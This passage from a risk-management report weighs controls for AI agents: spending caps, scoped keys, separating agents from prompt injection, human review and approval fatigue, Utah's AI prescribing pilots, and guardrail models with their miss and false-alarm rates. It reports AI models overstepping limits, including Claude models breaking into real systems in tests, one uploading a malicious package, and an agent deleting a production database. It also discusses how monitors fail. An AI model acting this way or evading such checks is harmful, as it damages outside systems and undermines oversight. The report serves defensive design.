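**Spending caps.** The retailer needs a daily cap on total refunds as well as a cap on each refund. Its agent handles about 550 requests a day, so even with a £50 cap on each refund, a fault that made it approve every request could cost about £27,000 a day. A daily cap of £5,000 would limit the loss over a weekend to £10,000. Terminal 3 sets its payroll ceiling before each run, at the total of base salaries plus a margin. The retailer could similarly base its daily cap on normal refunds plus a margin.

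Caps mostly protect the retailer's own money and can harm customers. If the agent reaches its daily cap during the January returns, it should pass the remaining requests to employees rather than refuse them.

**Credentials.** The six agencies recommend replacing permanent digital keys with ones that expire when the job is done. This helps if someone steals a key or an agent finds an old one. But a key's scope also matters, because an agent that used the PocketOS token within an hour of its creation could have done the same damage.

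A deployer can limit a key's scope only if its supplier offers keys with limited scope. IMDA advises firms to ask suppliers for such keys and, if they can't get them, to look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

**Sandboxes and reversible actions.** IMDA recommends isolated environments particularly for agents that run code. They are less useful for the retailer's agent, which has to change real accounts and make real payments. Reversible actions suit this agent better. For example, the retailer could turn each closure into a 30-day suspension, after which the account closes unless the customer objects. The customer has to receive a notice, or the 30 days may pass before anyone discovers a mistake.

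Anyone can write to a customer-service agent, and a message may contain text intended to redirect the agent. The six agencies recommend using separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries between them. IMDA adds that agents should exchange information in a fixed format, because free text can carry unintended instructions.

At the retailer, one agent could read the customer's message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list. A second component, with access to the refund tool, would see only the form. A customer could still lie about a missing parcel, as customers already do to employees, but could not use the message to give the refund tool new instructions.

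### How much an agent can still do

Narrower permissions are little use if they stop the agent from doing its job. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an agent can still do its job under a system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads untrusted material, such as incoming emails, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

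In tests on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, banking, travel and messaging, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its protections in force. A system without them completed 84 per cent. The protections therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

That is a modest loss for strong protection, but the retailer's result could be better or worse. The test assumes that the user is honest and that the danger comes from material the agent reads. The retailer's user may be the impostor, in which case a plan that follows the user's request faithfully gives no protection. But the retailer's tasks are more repetitive than AgentDojo's, so strict limits may get in the way less often.

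Another of IMDA's case studies shows how a firm can divide tasks by permission. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. The company scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
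| 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30 per cent | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10 per cent | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

So the agent could finish most requests without an engineer, even though Dayos kept it away from the most dangerous ones. The case study gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on, so this is evidence that the arrangement is workable, not that it is safe. The retailer also shouldn't copy the categories. A password reset is low-risk when a colleague requests it on an internal system, but Meta's assistant showed that it can be risky when a stranger does.

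A trial by Google and Singapore's government tested whether an agent that helped people apply for social assistance would leave irrelevant personal details out of the application. In a significant number of cases the agent included them, sometimes because it assumed it had to use everything it had received. IMDA suggests that findings like this can lead to more specific instructions. But the trial also suggests that where a firm knows in advance which details are irrelevant, withholding them from the agent would be more reliable than instructing it to leave them out.

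### What the limits cost

The cost has three parts: building the limit, maintaining it, and paying people to do what the agent no longer can. Suppose the retailer restricts its agent to the current customer's record and separates the refund tool from customers' messages. With invented figures, the yearly cost might be:

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 days at £600, spread over two years | £6,000 |
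| Upkeep | 8 days at £600 | £4,800 |
| Lost usefulness | 2,000 more requests for employees, at £4 each | £8,000 |
| Total | | £18,800 |

Lost usefulness is the largest item and the hardest to predict. The table assumes that employees take over an extra 1 per cent of requests. At 3 per cent, the total rises to £34,800. The retailer can estimate the share by running a sample of past requests with and without the limits and comparing how many the agent completes.

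It should then look at the requests the agent failed to complete. Some may be requests the agent should never have completed, such as a refund that previously went through only because the agent could search another customer's orders, and blocking those is a benefit of the limit.

Many limits cost far less than this. A payment system may already have a setting for a daily cap, and creating a read-only key may take an hour. A company would struggle to argue that such a cost was grossly disproportionate to any real risk to customers.

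Limiting an agent's access generally takes less work before launch, because other systems come to depend on that access. In another of the six agencies' imaginary cases, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time other agents come to rely on its output, so narrowing its access would mean changing them too.

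Upkeep is mostly preventing that kind of drift. The retailer needs a list of its agents and their permissions, and someone has to review it whenever a tool or a task changes. If agents pass work to one another, the reviewer also has to check their combined permissions. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent that receives work may use only the permissions it shares with the agent that sent the work. Otherwise an agent that can't issue refunds could pass the request to one that can.

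Both the Forum and the six agencies expect firms to start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. Relaxing a limit removes an existing control, so the warning about reverse ALARP applies. A firm can use six months of good results to justify a higher refund cap, but not a saving in employees' time.

### Checking that a limit works

A limit protects people only if it is enforced. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

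Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The tests relied on isolation that did not exist, and better-behaved models would not have repaired the connection. A specialist AI company made this mistake, so a retailer with a small IT department should expect to make similar ones.

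The remedy is to test each limit by trying to break it. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions stop them. The retailer could use dummy accounts to try to request another customer's record, issue a refund above the cap and authenticate with an expired key.

An engineer should test the limit by sending prohibited requests directly to the retailer's systems, using the agent's own credentials. The limit has to block such a request even when the agent is willing to make one. If the engineer only asks the agent to break the rule, the agent may refuse, and the test will appear to succeed even if the limit is missing.

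The retailer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent or a connected system, and at regular intervals in between, because a supplier may change a setting without notice. If a test fails, the retailer should suspend the affected tool until it has fixed and retested the limit. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA similarly include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

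For the worst harms, one tested limit may not be enough. If each limit has a 1 in 50 chance of being misconfigured, two independent limits would both fail in only 1 in 2,500 cases. But if the same engineer sets both in the same file, one slip could disable them together, and the chance of both failing could be close to 1 in 50. To protect the address of a customer in danger, the retailer could remove it from the records the agent can search and separately have its messaging system block any reply that contains it. Different people should set up and test these two limits.

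## Human review

Even with narrower permissions, the retailer's agent can still refuse a refund that is due, give bad advice, or change an email address for an impostor who has passed the identity check. An employee who reviews the agent's work might catch some of these errors. Safety engineers would class this review as a procedure, the weakest kind of control, but many firms will think of it first because it needs little engineering.

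### Four forms of review

| Form | What the employee does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Accepts or rejects everything the agent proposes to do | Any visible error, before it does harm | Errors the employee overlooks, and wrongful refusals |
| Approval of selected actions | Accepts or rejects certain actions, such as refunds over £100 | Visible errors in those actions | Errors in all the others |
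| Sampling afterwards | Checks a share of finished cases | Faults that repeat, and errors the retailer can still put right | Most one-off errors, and harm that nobody can undo |
| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the agent's activity and can halt it | Surges and runaway faults | Isolated errors, and anything too fast for a person |

Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook. An approval queue lists the agent's proposed actions, and an agent that tells a customer no refund is due isn't proposing one. If the retailer wants an employee to see refusals, it has to treat them as actions.

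Approving only selected actions requires a rule for choosing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, partly because programmers can review the edits later. Riskier steps, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, need a check first. Another AI model does this check, but the retailer could use the same rule to decide which actions its employees review. An engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses a different rule. He no longer approves the agent's individual actions in his own coding, but still does when the work touches other teams, where the harm would fall on others.

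Sampling is good at finding faults that repeat. If the agent gets one request in 1,000 wrong, that is 200 customers a year, and a 2 per cent sample would contain about four of them. The retailer can then look for the rest and repay them. But the sample has only a 2 per cent chance of including any particular customer, and a reviewer who finds a leaked address afterwards can't undo the leak.

A supervisor with a stop button may not be able to react before the harm is done. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Supervision suits slower failures, such as a fault that makes the agent approve every refund, provided someone is on duty whenever the agent is running and is allowed to stop it without asking a manager.

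### How well people check automated work

Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for a rare double jump of its pointer. Within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

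People also tend to trust a machine's output over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested it with a simulated flying task. People with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring the system than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it. An employee who checks an agent that is nearly always right faces all these difficulties.

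The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. These rates are consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop reading them, but they don't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe.

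To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers thought they were joining a coding study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was visible in the text.

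Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no systems of their own at stake, and comparing a refund with an order record is easier than reading computer commands, so the retailer's employees would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Still, the great majority of testers approved the command even though they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

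Users are much more critical of Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those it presents for approval. Many of those rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. This is a reason to require approval only for selected actions. People also get rid of prompts that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

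Even a small lapse rate among reviewers can change a decision. Di Francesco and colleagues assumed perfect inspectors in their weld example. If inspectors instead missed more than about 1 in 80 welds with lack of penetration, full automation would become cheaper than manual inspection for those welds.

The retailer should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors, as it would an automated checker. Airport security similarly adds false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Planted errors should also help reviewers stay alert, because reviewers will see errors more often.

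### What review costs

Suppose an employee costs the retailer £18 an hour, including overheads. The other figures below are also invented.

| Review | Cases a year | Minutes per case | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 200,000 | 2 | £120,000 |
| Every refused refund | 20,000 | 2 | £12,000 |
| Every change of email address | 10,000 | 5 | £15,000 |
| A 2 per cent sample afterwards | 4,000 | 5 | £6,000 |
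| One supervisor for 16 hours a day | – | – | £105,000 |

The time spent on each check matters most. Handling a request without the agent costs about £4 in staff time, so the agent saves up to £800,000 a year. Checking every request for two minutes uses up 15 per cent of that saving, and checking for ten minutes uses up 75 per cent. A ten-second glance costs 5p per request but probably catches very little. The retailer can count either the reviewers' wages or the lost saving as the cost of review, but not both, because they are the same money.

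Approval also causes delay, since the agent can't finish a request at night if nobody is there to approve it. Under ALARP, the retailer can count its own expense from the delay as a cost, but not the customers' waiting time. If 1,000 customers ring to ask where their refund is, at £4 a call, the retailer can add £4,000. It can't add the refunds it pays after a reviewer overturns a wrongful refusal, because it owed that money anyway.

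### How the agent's error rate changes the answer

The case for review weakens as the agent improves, because reviewers check the same number of cases but find fewer errors. The ratio to compare with the disproportion factor is:

cost of reviewing one case ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error)

Suppose reviewers check all 20,000 refused refunds, at 60p per check, and catch 75 per cent of the wrongful refusals. Each wrongful refusal costs a customer £40.

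| Wrongful refusals | Caught in a year | Harm prevented | Cost per error prevented | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 300 | £12,000 | £40 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 75 | £3,000 | £160 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | £600 | £800 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | £60 | £8,000 | 200 |

If the retailer has set a factor of 3 for this kind of loss, the threshold for reviewing an agent's refusals is an error rate of 1 in 150. The retailer must review the refusals of an agent that gets 1 in 50 wrong, but the cost of the same review is grossly disproportionate for an agent that gets 1 in 1,000 wrong.

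The ratio probably rises faster than the table shows, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If reviewers of the 1-in-1,000 agent caught only 25 per cent of its wrongful refusals, the ratio would be 60 instead of 20.

The harm per error matters just as much. Suppose a wrongly changed email address costs a customer £1,000 on average, and reviewers again catch 75 per cent of these errors. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewing all 10,000 changes costs £15,000, twice the £7,500 of harm it prevents. The retailer uses a factor of 5 for account takeovers, so it must keep this review until the error rate falls below 1 in 2,500. With a strong agent, the retailer could therefore stop reviewing refusals but still have to approve every change of email address.

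### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how to withdraw review as an AI system proves itself. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a company based in New York, announced a state-authorised pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
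|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

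Suppose physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, or in the first 500. By the rule of three, this would show:

| Clean cases | Error rate is probably below | Errors this still allows in 10,000 patients | Chance of not seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300 | 90 per cent |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 60 | 61 per cent |

A hundred cases without an error would show that the AI doesn't often prescribe badly. Even 500 would provide little evidence about rare, serious errors, so whether going ahead is justified depends on how much harm an error can do. These samples would be far too small for a drug that can kill, but Nolla chose acne partly because it considers the treatment low-risk.

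The 95 per cent target is also less strict than requiring no disagreements. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, and would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 1.6 to 11 per cent.

A reviewer can disagree with an AI without the AI having made an error, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, with a physician checking every renewal in the first phase. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician, so it didn't turn patients away by itself. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals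 and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the others.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all cases, which means the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. Doctronic would miss a 95 per cent target if only the first physician's view counted and meet it if either physician's approval were enough, so a firm has to decide how to count disagreements before it sees the results. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

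The state's own evidence is limited too. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't establish whether the third phase, in which physicians will check only a random sample, will be safe. For the third phase, the state relies on its rule that each phase must be shown to be safe before the next begins, and on its power to modify or cancel the pilot.

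### Reverse ALARP or a planned reduction

Withdrawing review just to save money would be reverse ALARP, but a firm may relax a control if there is new evidence that the risk is lower than people thought. A trial can provide such evidence even if the AI hasn't improved.

The calculation helps to tell the two apart. The ratio of cost to harm prevented can rise for three reasons:

- **The agent makes fewer errors.** The risk has fallen, so the firm has a proper reason to reconsider the review.
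- **The review costs more.** If wages rise and the firm drops the review for that reason alone, it is practising reverse ALARP.
- **Reviewers catch fewer errors.** The agent is as dangerous as before, and the firm needs to repair the review or replace it with a better control.

A firm can't tell from agreement rates whether its agent has improved or its reviewers have become less attentive, because both produce more approvals. The users' 97 per cent approval rate in Anthropic's figures would have met the agreement target in a trial like Nolla's. Before withdrawing review, a firm needs to plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, or have reviewers decide each case before they see the agent's answer.

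It also needs enough cases. To show that wrongful refusals are rarer than 1 in 150, the retailer needs about 450 clean cases, or 600 if reviewers catch only 75 per cent of errors. At 20,000 refusals a year, that takes less than two weeks. For changes of email address, the 1-in-2,500 threshold requires 7,500 clean cases, or 10,000 after the same correction. Collecting 10,000 would take a full year, and the model will probably have changed by then. The retailer may never be able to justify ending its review of email changes on the agent's record alone, although it could replace the review with a stronger control.

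Nolla's pilot looks more like a planned reduction. It had published targets before it began, an outside body decides whether the company may proceed, and some review remains at every stage. Its weak point is the small number of cases. Moving from approval to review within a week seems reasonable for acne treatment, where a physician can often correct a mistake before it does much harm. Moving from checking everyone to checking 10 per cent is harder to defend if one patient in 200 could still be getting the wrong prescription. If that were true and the pilot grew to 1,000 patients a month, about five would get the wrong prescription each month, and the sample would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. The company would then depend on patients to report side effects.

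A plan to reduce human review should also allow for restoring it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted AI system without the scrutiny it first received. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partly guards against this in Nolla's case. All parties must sign any amendment to the company's plan, and Nolla can't use its exemption for services outside that plan. The retailer has no regulator to sign such changes, so it should write down in advance which of its triggers for reassessing the agent would also restore full review.

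### Whether review mainly supplies someone to blame

Sceptics say firms keep a person in the process mainly so the person can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The evidence on approval fatigue lends some support to this objection. If the retailer gives an employee ten seconds per case and 500 cases a day, the employee will miss most errors but will still be named in the approval record.

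Under ALARP, human review counts as a benefit only to the extent that it prevents harm. A reviewer who catches nothing therefore contributes nothing, even if the signature is useful to the firm's lawyers. A review that catches 75 per cent of planted errors protects customers, regardless of who takes the blame for the errors it misses.

A firm can also have people review an AI's work without making them take the blame for its errors. Nolla's contract makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Physicians check the prescriptions, but the company can't use their involvement to disclaim that liability.

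Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Mello finds the contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI's errors injure patients.

A physician who could lose their licence may check an agent's decisions more carefully than someone with nothing at stake. But personal responsibility helps only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject the agent's decision. The retailer should set reviewers' daily caseload by how many errors planted as a test they catch, and take responsibility for any errors they had no fair chance of noticing.

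## Guardrail models

A guardrail model is a separate model or classifier that checks an agent's inputs, outputs and proposed actions. It can take over some of a human reviewer's checking, and it is not subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands the guardrail model caught stayed flat as sessions went on, while the share human testers caught fell.

### How the check fits into an agent's work

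An agent works in a loop. It proposes a tool call, such as issuing a refund. Ordinary software carries out the call, and the agent reads the result before choosing its next step. A guardrail can check incoming material, the proposed call before the software runs it, or the reply before the customer sees it. The retailer needs to check replies as well as calls, because the agent can give bad advice or reveal an address without making another call.

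*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed tool call and, if available, a description of the tools. It returns a brief analysis and three judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the call stems from instructions that a third party planted, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

Some designers deliberately limit the information given to the guardrail. Anthropic gives Claude Code's guardrail only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations because they could persuade the guardrail to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the guardrail can't check whether the agent looked up a reference number or invented it. That would be a serious gap for the retailer, whose guardrail has to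 compare a refund with the order record.

If the guardrail flags an action, the software can end the task, return the reason to the agent so it can try something safer, or pass the case to a person. Mou and colleagues prefer returning the reason because ending the task also stops legitimate work. Claude Code also returns the reason, but hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

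*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole process with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, where they need no check. A reviewer model examines the other 720 and rejects 7. The agent finds a safer way forward in 4 of those cases and asks the user in the other 3.

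Retrying will help the retailer less than it helps a coding agent, which can often reach its goal by another route. There may be only one way to pay a refund, so an employee will have to review most of the refunds that the guardrail blocks.

### Classifiers, judges and fixed rules

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe actions. It is usually small and fast, but it may fail on cases unlike its examples. Filters designed for harmful content in chat can miss unsafe actions such as a payment to the wrong person, which need not contain any offensive words. When Mou and colleagues tried two such filters on steps from AgentDojo, the filters caught only 1.7 and 22 per cent of the unsafe ones.

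A second language model can instead act as a judge, reading the firm's written policy alongside the conversation. This suits rules such as "the customer must confirm first", which depend on what the customer said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested such a judge on simulated customer-service tasks. On 50 airline tasks, the share that one agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46 to 58 per cent. On 114 retail tasks, the gain was one task. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of the judge, the agent failed every airline task that required it to change something.

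Software can apply fixed rules without calling a model for each decision. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model once to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary software then applied in microseconds. In simulated retail tasks, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Their version of a judge that read the conversation before every change made airline tasks take 74 per cent longer.

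Model-written rules still need checking. In one raw draft, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the two lookups that the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could have started. Rules also cover only what somebody has encoded. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the rules had left out, including one on where a refund should go. The retailer should use fixed rules for whatever it can state exactly, such as the refund cap, and a model for the rest.

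### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. When harmful actions are rare, the false-alarm rate determines most of the workload.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 90 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If each of the retailer's 200,000 yearly requests involves one checked action, 200 of those actions are harmful. The guardrail catches 180 of them and also flags 3,996 harmless ones, about 22 false alarms for each true one. In general:

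false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − h) ÷ h(1 − m)

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Halving the miss rate would catch 10 more harmful actions a year and hardly affect the workload. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 2,000 checks. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, the false ones take up this much time:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | False alarms per true alarm | Staff hours a year |
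|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per cent | 799 | 4 | 67 |
| 2 per cent | 3,996 | 22 | 333 |
| 20 per cent | 39,960 | 222 | 3,330 |

The work in the last row is roughly two full-time jobs. A better agent doesn't reduce it. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would still produce about 4,000 false alarms, but the guardrail would catch only 18 harmful actions. Approval fatigue would probably get worse too.

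Most false alarms involve honest customers waiting for a refund. If the software blocked every flagged refund without employee review, the guardrail would prevent 180 harmful actions but wrongly refuse up to 4,000 refunds. The retailer would have to subtract the harm of those refusals from the guardrail's benefit. It should also check whether false alarms affect some groups of customers more often than others.

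### What tests have found

Measured rates vary widely. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several guardrails on individual actions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested others on whole runs, counting a run as flagged if the guardrail flagged any step. *PROBE* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on 207 possible policy violations.

| Guardrail | Measured by | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
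|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic | 17% of 52 real actions | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Codex's Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| TS-Guard, a classifier | Zheng and colleagues | 25.3% of actions | 5.6% of actions |
| AgentDoG, a classifier | Zheng and colleagues | 1.2% of actions | 73.5% of actions |
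| DreamGuard, a classifier | Lin and colleagues | 23.1% of AgentDojo runs | 29.4% of AgentDojo runs |
| GuardAgent, which uses a language model | Lin and colleagues | 42.2% of AgentDojo runs | 30.6% of AgentDojo runs |
| A language-model judge | *PROBE* | 4 of 42 violations | 121 of 165 other cases |

The two best false-alarm rates come from companies testing their own products on their own employees' work, which is mostly coding. Anthropic's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode did much worse, missing 81 per cent of harmful actions and flagging 19.8 per cent of harmless ones. This summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand, and the test may be harder than ordinary use because it varied how clearly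 the user had specified the task. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode's rules had let through without showing them to the guardrail.

Results also depend heavily on the test set. Lin and colleagues' DreamGuard wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless runs on the set they trained it on, but 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo with the same settings.

Rates per action also look better than rates per task. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per call, a task with 50 checked calls has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at its customer Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

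What counts as a miss can itself be unclear. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated evaluators with human judgements of whether customer-service agents had followed policy. No evaluator did better than always answering "compliant", and the human annotators agreed with each other only 65 to 74 per cent of the time. Before the retailer tests a guardrail, its staff need to agree on which refunds break the policy.

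DreamGuard took an unnoticeable 0.025 seconds per check on average, while GuardAgent took 5 to 7 seconds, a delay that would be more awkward on the phone than in an email. Published prices are scarce. Anthropic describes its guardrail as using a small number of extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and in August 2026 it stopped charging for them on several plans. Kang and colleagues cut the cost of each trial by about 13 per cent by using a smaller judge, but this halved the 12-point improvement on airline tasks.

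Deliberate attackers can get more past a guardrail than its miss rate on ordinary mistakes suggests.

### When the agent and the guardrail make the same mistake

If an agent wrongly goes ahead in 10 per cent of the cases it should refuse, and its guardrail misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, 1 per cent of those cases will get through only if the guardrail's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors. A guardrail built on the same model may misread the same sentence in the refund policy as the agent did, which would make the share higher.

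When both have the same miss rate m, the chance that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose 2,000 requests a year call for a refusal, and compare independent misses with a correlation of 0.5:

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent should refuse | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests where it wrongly goes ahead | 200 | 200 |
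| Of those, requests the guardrail also misses | 20 | 110 |
| Guardrail's miss rate on this agent's errors | 10% | 55% |

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but there is evidence that language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Buying the guardrail from a different company should therefore help, but probably won't make its misses independent.

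Neither paper measured how much an agent's errors overlap with its guardrail's. Anthropic's account of its own guardrail's misses comes closer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guardrail recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. The agent had presumably misread the user's wishes in much the same way.

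A guardrail that shares the agent's model can still be useful. Kang and colleagues found that asking an agent to check its own actions raised its airline score by 4 points, while a separate check by the same model raised it by 12. The difference is only four tasks out of 50, so the result needs to be replicated.

The retailer can collect the harmful actions its own agent proposes in trials and count how many the guardrail catches, so it doesn't have to estimate the correlation. Examples written by testers or taken from another firm's agent could make the guardrail look much better than it is.

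### Whether a cheap guardrail is enough

Each guardrail check costs a fraction of a penny, so a guardrail may seem reasonably practicable almost everywhere. A firm could hardly argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk of paying a customer's refund to a stranger.

However, dealing with alarms may account for most of the cost. At £18 an hour, a five-minute check costs £1.50. With the 90 per cent catch rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate used earlier, preventing one harmful action takes about £35 of staff time if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and about £3,300 if 1 in 100,000 is. Spending £3,300 would be grossly disproportionate to a £40 loss, though perhaps not to the loss of an account. So the presumption in favour of a guardrail is strong for actions that can seriously hurt someone, but it doesn't extend to everything an agent does.

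A firm might also argue that its guardrail makes a stronger measure unnecessary. Suppose an agent's mistakes with one tool would cost customers £20,000 a year, removing the tool would cost the firm £10,000, and the disproportion factor is 3. Without a guardrail, removal costs half its benefit, so the firm must remove the tool. If the firm first installs a guardrail that catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, £2,000 of harm remains. Removal then costs five times its benefit, so the firm can apparently refuse it.

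The firm should consider removing the tool first and then judge the guardrail by what it adds, even though spending £10,000 to prevent the last £2,000 of harm looks wasteful. Eliminating a hazard comes before screening for it in the order of controls, and HSE doesn't let a dutyholder choose a cheaper option that protects people less if the better one is reasonably practicable.

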